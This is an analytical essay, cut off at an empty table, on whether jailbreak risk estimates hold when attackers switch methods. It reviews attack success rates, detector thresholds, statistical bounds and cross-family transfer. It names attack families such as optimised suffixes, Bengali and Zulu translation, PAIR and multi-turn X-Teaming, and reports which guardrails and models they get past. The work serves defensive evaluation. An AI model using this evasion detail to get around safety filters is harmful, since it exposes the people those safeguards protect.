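# Do Jailbreak Risk Estimates Hold When Attackers Change Their Methods?

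## What a jailbreak risk estimate measures

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input meant to make the model comply anyway. The attacker usually keeps the harmful request but changes how it is presented, for example by placing it inside a story or translating it into a language in which the model had little safety training. Jailbreaks made by the same method form an attack family. Examples include persuasive rewriting and optimised suffixes, which are strings of characters that a search program finds and the attacker adds to the end of the request.

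Before release, and often afterwards, developers attack their own systems with known jailbreaks and count how many get through. They use the count to produce a risk estimate, which is the estimated probability that the system fails on an attack drawn from a stated distribution. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) says that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical evidence. But attackers keep inventing new methods. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does not claim to list every jailbreak technique, because the space of them is "large and evolving". Whether an estimate made with old attacks holds for new ones depends first on what it measured.

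### Attack success and detection

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which in its simplest form is the share of attack attempts that produce harmful output. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured it for the industry consortium MLCommons in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight models with downloadable weights, first plainly and then rewritten with eleven known attacks. The models responded harmfully to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the rewritten ones, and the second figure is the ASR.

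Other studies count harmful requests instead of attempts, and score a request as a success if any of many tries works. This can greatly raise the reported success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak, 50 times each and with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. An earlier study, using a different judge, had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each.

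That judge is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. On responses that people had labelled, the MLCommons judge marked 16.4% of the harmful ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. These error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark. A judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe responses would report an ASR of at least 37.9% for any system, and the measured ASR was about half that. The judge's accuracy therefore depends on which responses it grades, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

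Many deployed systems also have a detector, or guardrail, which is a separate filter that scores each input or draft answer and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Developers choose the threshold by running the detector on a calibration set, a set of labelled examples that can also be used to compute a risk estimate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) calibrate on harmless prompts alone. They set the threshold at the score that only 5% of those prompts exceed, or 1% in a stricter setting. A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

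The share of jailbreaks a safeguard catches and the share of harmless requests it flags mean little on their own. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) found that one commercial product, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

When a detector screens inputs, an attack produces a harmful output only if the detector misses it and the model then complies. The chance of a harmful output is therefore the chance that the detector misses the attack times the chance that the model complies with an attack the detector has missed. Because the model may refuse by itself, the detector's miss rate can be higher than the rate at which the whole system fails.

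In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured both how often a detector caught attacks and how often the attacks drew harmful output. They placed the detector Prompt Guard in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Prompt Guard missed all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali and every attack by X-Teaming, a method that attacks the model over several turns of conversation. The detection rate was 0% in both cases, but the Bengali prompts drew harmful output 4.4% of the time and X-Teaming 91% of the time. Tehabsim and colleagues accordingly present their detection rates as a measure of attack prompts detected, and make no claim about harmful outputs prevented.

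### Every estimate belongs to a distribution of attacks

Kaur argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because it also depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the testers drew their sample. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability has no definite value until someone specifies which harmful requests attackers make, what counts as success and under what conditions the attackers work.

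For the question of new attacks, the most useful way to write this down is by family. Let Q be a distribution of attacks, πₖ the share of those attacks that belong to family k, and rₖ the system's failure rate on family k. The risk is then a weighted average:

R(Q) = π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + … + πₖrₖ

Testing can measure how often each type of attack succeeds, but attackers determine how often each type is used. In the MLCommons results, role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time on average, while attacks in the weakest category succeeded 12.0% of the time. If attackers used only these two categories, with four role-play attacks for every one from the weakest category, the risk would be about 31%. If the proportions were reversed, it would fall to about 17% without any change in the models. The published 18.65% is likewise an average for the mix of attacks that the benchmark's designers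 chose.

Nobody has good data on the real shares. Kaur compared two widely used sets of test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found clear differences, but those queries come from ordinary use. Measuring how close the test sets are to real attack traffic would require a large public corpus of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

A family's failure rate is also an average. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one encoding attack on the model Mistral-7B in 36 configurations. The mean success rate was about 16%, but a tester who tried only one configuration could have reported a rate as low as 0% or as high as 81%. For each of the 100 test requests, at least one configuration succeeded.

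The same dependence affects detectors, for harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions. With Llama 2 as the model behind the detector, the same threshold flagged 23.6% of prompts from real chatbot users.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a developer makes 300 independent jailbreak attempts, all from known families, and none succeeds. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of no successes in 300 attempts would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% for p = 1%. A system with a failure rate above 1% would therefore produce this result less than one time in twenty, so the developer can state 1% as a 95% upper bound. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n attempts with no successes. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.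 By Kaur's figures, a bound of 1% takes 299 prompts with no successes, 0.1% takes 2,995 and 0.01% takes almost 30,000.

The word "independent" matters here. Test prompts often come in batches made from one template, and prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 1.9. The 300 attempts are then worth about 158, and the bound is nearer 2% than 1%. (Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide, not an exact calculation.)

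Now let a new family appear. Say that 5% of later attempts use it and that it succeeds 60% of the time, while the other 95% come from the old families in their old proportions. The bound on the known families leaves the total risk at up to

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%

This 3.95% total is almost four times the developer's figure, and three of the 3.95 points come from attacks that make up a twentieth of the traffic. A bigger test of the old families would not have revealed these attacks. With 3,000 clean attempts instead of 300, the bound on the known families drops to 0.1% and the total to about 3.1%. With 30,000, the total is 3.01%. The total stays above 3% however many old attacks the developer runs, because those three points come from a family that the test did not contain.

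The 60% is an assumption, but not an extreme one. When Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any guardrail, eight of their nine attack methods had success rates between 2% and 49%, averaging about 15%. The ninth, X-Teaming, succeeded 91% of the time, which could not have been predicted from the results of the other eight.

### Exchangeability and the ways it fails

A developer who applies a bound from tested attacks to future ones has to assume that the future attacks resemble the tested ones. This assumption usually takes the form of exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and future examples would not change their joint distribution, so the order of the prompts carries no statistical information. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from a single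 distribution. It is enough for conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds from calibration scores so that the error rate stays bounded, but the zero-failure bound also needs independence.

A new attack family clearly violates the assumption that the order of attempts carries no information. Suppose 300 test attempts are followed by 100 later ones, five of which belong to the new family. If the assumption held, those five would be scattered at random among the 400, and the chance of all five landing in the last 100 would be about 1 in 1,100.

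Distribution shift means any difference between the distribution the calibration set came from and the one encountered in use. The term covers changes that need quite different fixes.

The mildest change is a new mix of known attack families. The shares πₖ change but the failure rates rₖ do not, so a developer who has measured each rate well can recompute the sum. A pooled test may not allow this. If the 300 clean attempts covered ten families with 30 attempts each, the 1% bound holds only for that even mix. The 30 clean attempts for any single family give a bound of about 9.5%, which is the bound that applies if all attackers settle on one method. Qian and colleagues treat each attack method as its own distribution and distinguish a new mix of known methods from the arrival of an unseen one. They build their alarm only for the unseen method.

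Covariate shift is broader than a new mix of known families, which is the special case where the inputs within each family look as they did before. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but f(x), the chance that the system fails on input x, stays the same. For example, an attacker might apply a familiar style of persuasion to a subject that no tester thought of, and the system would have failed on those prompts just as often last year, had anyone sent them. Knowing that f is unchanged helps little where nobody has measured it. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which all the failures lie in a region that contains almost none of the test inputs but almost all of the inputs from real users. The test then finds no failures, but without some further assumption linking the two distributions, this result puts no upper limit on the risk in use.

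In the remaining case, f itself changes, so the same input fails at a different rate, as can happen when a model is upgraded. In discussing the MLCommons results, Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold for encoded attacks, below which a model answers harmlessly only because it cannot decode the request. A stronger model decodes it and may comply unless its safety training covered requests in that form. Old test results on encoded prompts would then be weak evidence about the stronger model.

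A new attack family can involve all of these changes at once. It takes a share of the traffic from older families, brings prompts unlike any in the calibration set, and can change the relation between input and failure. If the developer leaves the model and its settings alone, a new family doesn't change the chance of failure on a given complete text. But practical estimates usually rely on summaries of the text, such as its topic or a detector's score, and the model can fail at very different rates on prompts with the same summary. Prompt Guard let through both the Bengali prompts and the X-Teaming attacks. Harmful requests in Bengali did damage about 4% of the time once they passed the filter, and a developer who expected the same rate from X-Teaming would have been wrong by a factor of twenty. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, has good reason to look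 for prompts that cause failures more often than others with the same summary.

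## Estimating failure probability for a known attack

Even when testers already have the attack, their estimate can be wrong because attackers can make far more attempts than the testers did, and because the worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test of practical size. Since 2025, several groups have adapted standard statistical tools to both problems. Their methods hold the attack fixed, so they show how good an estimate can get before anyone invents a new attack.

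### From a hundred tries to a thousand

In many attacks, a failed try may succeed when repeated, because a program may scramble the prompt differently each time and the model's answers vary. ASR@N is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N tries succeeds. Measuring it directly for N = 1,000 on 159 requests takes 159,000 tries. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a method they call SABER to predict ASR@N from 100 tries per request.

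The prediction depends on how much vulnerability varies between requests. Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds on a given request. The chance that N independent tries all fail is then (1 − p)ᴺ, and averaging over requests gives

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᴺ]

where E stands for the average. The average of p is not enough to work this out, because the result depends on the whole spread of p. Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). The share of requests that survive N tries then has an exact formula. When α = 1 it is just β/(β + N).

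If each request's chance of success per try, p, follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution, the mean chance is 1%. The formula then gives a success rate of 1% after one try, about 50% after 100 (1 − 99/199) and 91% after 1,000 (1 − 99/1,099). If every request instead had p = 1% exactly, the rate would be 63% after 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and almost 100% after 1,000. Testing each request once would give 1% in both cases. The rates diverge with more tries because under Beta(1, 99) the easy requests succeed early and the later tries go to harder ones. About 9% of the requests have a success chance below 0.1% per try.

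SABER has three steps. The tester runs n tries on every request and counts the successes, then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely, and finally extrapolates with

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)ᵅ

So α determines how quickly the share of unbroken requests falls as tries increase. With α = 1, ten times as many tries leave a tenth as many requests unbroken, while with α = 0.16 they leave 69% as many. The formula implies that a small α means slow growth, although Feng and colleagues at one point describe it as a sign of fast growth. The shortcut works best when both numbers of tries are well above β. For Beta(1, 99), it would use the 50% at 100 tries to forecast 95% at 1,000, when the correct figure is 91%. A correction in the paper removes that error by adding β + (α − 1)/2 to each number of tries.

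The obvious alternative is to put each request's observed success rate directly into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as unbreakable. If success rates follow Beta(1, 99), half of all requests would have no successes in 100 tries, and the forecast for 1,000 tries would stay near 50%, while the true value is 91%.

To test the method, Feng and colleagues ran three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One attack makes random changes to letters and capitals, another (ADV-LLM) is a model trained to write suffixes, and the third (Jailbreak-R1) is a model trained to rewrite prompts. They used two judges, which made twelve combinations, and measured the true success rates for each with 10,000 real tries per request. When SABER used 100 tries to predict the success rate at 1,000, it was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for the obvious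 alternative. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the twelve results average 1.66.) For three combinations, they also estimated how many tries an attacker needs to reach a 95% success rate. The estimates were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

These forecasts are good, but they tend to underestimate the risk. Nine of the twelve were too low and two were too high. The largest miss, a forecast of 83% when the actual rate was 89%, came from a combination that only marginally passed the statistical check on the Beta assumption. Two other combinations failed the check. The Beta curve also implies that the attack eventually succeeds on every request. If some requests are unbreakable, the success rate levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula with such a ceiling. A hundred failed tries aren't enough to distinguish an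 unbreakable request from one that succeeds once in 100,000 tries.

The forecast covers one set of requests under one combination of attacker, model and judge. Feng and colleagues warn that a different set of requests could change α, β and every extrapolation from them.

### How many answers before the first unsafe one

ASR@N describes a whole set of requests, but a developer may want to know how many times a model must answer a single prompt to produce an unsafe answer. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) call this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling and set a lower bound on it for each new prompt. They aim for the true number to be at least as high as the bound for, say, 90% of prompts. If every answer to a prompt had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the right bound would be 11, because the first ten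 answers would all be safe with probability 0.99¹⁰, or just over 90%.

A well-behaved model may not give its first unsafe answer until after more samples than the tester can pay for. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before some patients have died, and Davidov and colleagues use their methods. They train a model to predict the bound from the text of the prompt, then check its predictions on held-out prompts and adjust them until the bound fails for an estimated 10% of prompts or fewer. This is a form of conformal prediction. To save money, they sample answers for only some of the held-out prompts, chosen at random with known probabilities, and give more weight to those that were less likely to be chosen.

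They tried this on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, wrote the second half of each sentence, and a toxicity classifier marked each completion as safe or unsafe. After about 30 million completions, the bounds held for close to the intended 90% of test prompts at every sampling budget. The formal guarantee is a little below 90% because it subtracts an allowance for the limited number of calibration prompts. With the roughly 20,000 used here, that allowance is at least three percentage points at 95% confidence.

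This guarantee covers new prompts drawn independently from the same source as the calibration prompts. In the experiment, the prompts were sentence openings, and none were jailbreaks. The method allows successive answers to one prompt to depend on each other, so in principle it could cover an attacker who revises the prompt after each refusal, if the calibration attacks came from the same procedure. But the 90% is an average over prompts. If one attack made up 5% of them, the bound could fail every time that attack appeared and still hold for 90% overall. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups and that a shift in the prompts could undermine it.

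### Failures too rare to see in a test

A deployed model may answer millions of times as many queries as its testers sent. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict how likely the worst of those queries are to cause a failure, using a small test with no failures. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Few queries have a probability of exactly zero, so even a test with no failures contains information about which queries came closest to causing one.

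The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, fits a straight line to them on a suitable scale, and extends the line. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000, so that the exponent shrinks by a third. If the pattern continues, the highest probability will be about one in 460 among 10,000 queries and about one in 60 among 100,000.

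Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, extrapolating from at most 1,000 queries to as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst query came within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general, because a computer can calculate it without sampling. In a smaller test with answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

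In a successor paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) aim to replace that stand-in. Sampling an ordinary model until a rare harmful answer appears is slow, so they alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely and sample from this unsafe version. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one, which removes the bias introduced by the alteration. The estimates match those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 samples can measure a probability of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights.

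Angell and colleagues also found that testing one response per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 plain harmful requests once each with its most likely response, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. The researchers then had another model reword each request in 25 ordinary ways, without attempting a jailbreak. In one case, rewording raised the chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19%.

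Failure probability varies so much between wordings that the estimate for a single prompt is a poor guide to other wordings of the same request. A large sample of wordings did better. Angell and colleagues measured 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and used them to predict the worst cases among the other 70% with good results. But one model wrote all of the rewordings and the split was random, so nearly all of the "unseen" queries would have been new wordings of requests already in the measured sample.

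Some methods estimate the probability of a rare failure through a series of milder events instead of sampling the failure directly. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 might be split into four stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, and a tester can estimate each chance from a modest sample. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations, though they studied answers that were far too long or repetitive, not jailbreaks. They generated prompts with a mathematical procedure built on a second language model, and changing that second model changes the probabilities. They therefore describe their results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the failures happen in use.

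### Conversations drawn from a stated distribution

Jailbreaks that unfold over several turns are harder to sample because the number of possible conversations is enormous. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) define a probability distribution over conversations and sample from it. Their method, C3LLM, produces what they call a certification, which is a range for the chance that a conversation drawn at random from that distribution leads to a catastrophic answer.

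Their main tests use 68 harmful goals, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, three language models wrote questions that relate to it but look less harmful, and Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues kept 100. They linked questions with similar meanings to form a network, and defined four ways of drawing a conversation:

- Random questions in any order, each with a 20% chance of a known jailbreak text in front.
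- A path through linked questions, ending anywhere.
- A path through linked questions that ends close to the harmful goal.
- A path that moves towards the goal when the model answers and tends to back away when it refuses.

They drew 50 conversations for each goal and sampling method, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and computed a 95% confidence interval. A sample of 50 is valid however many conversations are possible, but it gives a wide interval. Even if none of the 50 contains a catastrophic answer, the interval extends to 7.1%.

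The estimates depended heavily on how the conversations were sampled. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the median interval was 3% to 21% with random questions and jailbreak texts, and 20% to 47% with paths that ended near the goal. For DeepSeek-R1 on chemical and biological weapons, the order was reversed, at 55% to 82% with random questions and jailbreak texts and 23% to 51% with paths that ended near the goal. The models, goals and questions were the same within each comparison. Each interval is sound for its own distribution but does not bound the failure probability under the others. The last of the four distributions includes an attacker who reacts to refusals, but only by following the testers' rule.

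Developers with real users can take the distribution from past traffic instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI has a new model continue conversations sampled from real use and counts the misbehaviour. In six of nine categories of forbidden content, this predicted the rates after release better than deliberately difficult prompts did. It was not clearly more accurate than simply assuming each rate would stay the same as before the release. The simulation will also not include any attack that nobody used in the sampled period.

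### The settings of a single attack

Naming an attack does not fix its distribution either, because most attacks have settings. Besides the encoding attack with its 36 configurations, Maple and colleagues tested PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. They ran PAIR in nine configurations, combining three persuasion styles with one to three rounds of rewriting.

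Maple and colleagues propose two measures to report beside the success rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is

(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

taken over all the configurations tested. It is 0 when every configuration works equally well and approaches 1 when only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of harmful requests on which at least one configuration succeeds.

| Attack and model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
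|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, a tester would report an attack success rate of 17% for the best configuration or 2.7% for the average, but an attacker who tried all 36 configurations would succeed on 43% of the requests.

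Both measures depend on which configurations the tester includes. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded. Leaving them out would raise the mean from 2.7% to 8.1% and lower the Variant Sensitivity Measure from 0.84 to 0.52, even though the attack and the model would be the same.

Union Coverage is also hard to interpret. Maple and colleagues read the gap between it and the best single configuration as a sign that different configurations break different requests, but trying more configurations also means making more attempts, which can raise coverage on its own. With three rounds of PAIR on Mistral-7B, the three styles succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests. If all requests were equally vulnerable and the outcomes were independent, at least one style would succeed on 93% of them by chance alone. The measured figure was 88%. Running the best configuration for the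 same total number of attempts would show how much of the gap comes from variety and how much from repetition, but Maple and colleagues report no such comparison. The 88% is real exposure for a defender in either case, but it doesn't show that the different settings were responsible.

### Why none of this reaches a new attack

If the source of the attacks stays the same, these methods justify two kinds of extrapolation. A developer can extrapolate from a hundred tries to a thousand, with errors of a few percentage points. The developer can also extrapolate from failures common enough to observe to failures perhaps a thousand times rarer, with larger errors. Both extrapolations rely on an assumption about the shape of a distribution that the test has only partly sampled. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they leave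 shifts between the two for later work.

A different attack family has its own distribution, rather than being a rarer part of the same one. Feng and colleagues ran three attacks on the same 159 requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the same judge, the fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM, 0.37 for random text changes and 0.99 for Jailbreak-R1. The ranking of the attacks can also depend on the number of tries. ADV-LLM does better than random text changes on the first try but has fallen behind by the fifteenth.

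A developer who had only ADV-LLM and applied SABER to 100 tries per request would have predicted a success rate of 74.3% after 1,000 tries. The true rate was 75.2% for ADV-LLM and 99.97% for Jailbreak-R1, so the forecast was accurate to within a point for the attack it was based on but about 25 points too low for the other. The stated uncertainty would not have indicated this error, because the forecast's standard deviation of 1.4 points over five repeated runs reflects random variation among ADV-LLM's own tries.

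## Do results on one attack family predict results on another?

The forecast from ADV-LLM was about 25 points too low for Jailbreak-R1, but that is a single pair of attacks. Results on different families might still be similar enough for tests of old attacks to roughly predict results on new ones. A risk estimate based on tested families holds for untested ones only if the failure rates are similar. Most experiments check only whether a defence built with one family also reduces failures on others, which is a weaker requirement. A defence that stops every attack of a known kind and 85% of a new kind is useful against both, but a developer who expected no failures from the new kind would miss a 15% failure rate.

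### The same attack on a different model

Jailbreak transfer often means that an attack developed on one model also works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 models with downloadable weights. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. They also measured how similar the models' internal representations are. A model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, and prompts with similar lists are neighbours. Two models count as similar if a prompt tends to have the same neighbours in both.

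Angell, Brinkmann and He found that when two models were very similar, the prompts that worked best on one reliably worked on the other. Less similar models gave mixed results. They then made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless prompts, which raised the similarity score in one pair from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, strong jailbreaks for the trained model worked better against the model it had learned from in all three pairs they tried. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in representations that models share.

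These experiments varied the model but not the attack, so shared representations don't settle whether results on one attack family predict results on another. Prompts would transfer between two models whether they shared one flaw that every attack exploits or twenty unrelated flaws. Success with one method would predict success with another only if both exploited the same flaw. The finding does suggest that a new attack family that works on one model will also work on similar models, so several developers' estimates could go out of date at the same time.

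Results can also carry over between topics. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared a new model's responses to five prompts with those of 50 models that had already been tested. Its best method predicted the new model's attack success rate with an average error of about 11 percentage points. The study counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Prompts about one kind of harm helped predict results on other kinds, and even harmless prompts helped. But all the attacks came from one collection, so the study shows that some models are generally more compliant than others, but not whether this holds for a new method of attack.

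### Predicting which prompts will succeed

A more direct test is to train a predictor of jailbreak success on known attacks, then test it on an attack left out of the training data. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 35 attack methods, 300 harmful requests and five small models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal representation of a prompt as input, to predict whether the model would comply. Half of the examples were successful jailbreaks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new prompts from attacks in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

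Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and left each out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the left-out attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing because they had learned signs of success that were signs of failure in the new attack. The probes did consistently better on a Mistral model without specific safety training. This may be because different attacks get around safety training in different ways, and this model had little of it.

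Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt, though they allow that a common feature may exist that their probes were too simple to find. Their test is also harder than a detector's task of telling attacks from harmless prompts, where recognising a harmful topic can help. Every prompt in their test is an attempt to get a harmful answer, so recognising the topic doesn't help a probe.

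### Good ranking, poor detection

Even that easier task can go wrong on a single family. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, and a baseline that measures how improbable the text is, against twelve attack families on four models. One of the internal detectors, MTK, compares each new prompt with a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, and another is a linear probe trained on the same bank. The bank contains no examples of the twelve families, so the experiment measures how well each detector handles attacks that were not used to build it.

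Developers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, an attack that adds an optimised suffix to the request. But with a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts, the detector caught only 0.2% of SAA prompts.

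Both figures can be right. Suppose every SAA prompt scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the top 5%. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed detects none of the SAA prompts. Lowering the threshold slightly can greatly increase detection. On Llama-2, allowing a false-positive rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4% raised MTK's detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100%.

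The table gives MTK's detection rates at the 5% setting for six of the twelve families. SAA and nanoGCG use optimised suffixes, Zulu is a translation attack, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates. DrAttack breaks a request into parts, and PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the request.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
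| nanoGCG | 42.9% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Mean of all twelve | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

A developer who used MTK on Llama-3 and had tested the other eleven attack families would have expected to catch about 80% of SAA prompts. Results on another model would not have helped either, because Mistral has the best result for SAA and the worst for AutoDAN.

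The published SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, which might have explained why MTK missed them. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore combined the suffixes with 850 different requests. MTK still detected only 0.7% of these prompts on Llama-3. It detected 96.9% of the same requests without the suffixes, so the misses were due to the attack method rather than the topic.

The linear probe missed SAA on Llama-3 for another reason. Its AUROC was 0.586, little better than guessing, so moving the threshold would not have helped much. The baseline caught only 12% to 25% of attacks on average across the families at a 5% false-positive setting, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models even at 1%, so SAA is easy to detect with the right signal. At the 1% setting, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families.

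### Fixing one gap can open others

A developer who has examples of a new attack family can add them to the detector's references. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful references with prompts that resembled SAA but did not appear in the test. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while mean detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Using 200 ordinary harmful prompts instead had almost no effect, so the resemblance to SAA caused both changes.

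Whether this is an improvement depends on which attacks people use. If SAA makes up a share π of attacks and the other eleven families split the rest equally, the new references add 0.998π to the overall detection rate through SAA and subtract 0.058(1 − π) through the other families. The repaired detector therefore catches more attacks in total than the old one only if SAA makes up more than about 5.5% of attacks.

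The pattern was similar on Vicuna, where SAA detection rose from 1.1% to 100% and mean detection of the other families fell from 56.3% to 49.2%. On Mistral, the repair lowered both, with SAA detection falling from 43.8% to 32.4% and the mean for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Tehabsim and colleagues explain that MTK flags prompts whose relation to the references is unusual, rather than prompts close to harmful ones, so adding harmful examples can have unexpected results.

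Mistral's starting figure of 43.8% is also far below the 100% in the table because MTK's results depend heavily on which references are in the bank. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the bank, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The table uses the random seed in MTK's released configuration. Of the 50 seeds they tested, that one gave the best average AUROC for three models and the second best for the fourth. Across all 50, which also change other parts of the setup, median detection of SAA on Mistral was 30.3%. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the released seed did so well, but a reader who saw only its results would have overestimated how well MTK usually performs.

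Results also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target. Much of the apparent success against unfamiliar attacks came from thresholds that flagged too many harmless prompts. On Llama-2, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on average with the curated threshold, but only 57.0% after Tehabsim and colleagues reset it on real users' prompts.

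### Guardrails that rank differently on different attacks

Detectors that read the prompt's text show similar gaps. Wang and colleagues tested a range of guardrails for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against nine attacks. The table compares WildGuard, a language model that classifies the prompt, with GradientCuff, which uses signals from inside the protected model. The guardrails' developers may have used some of these attacks during development, so the results compare attack families but don't strictly test performance on unseen ones.

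| Attack | WildGuard misses | GradientCuff misses | Harmful output with WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
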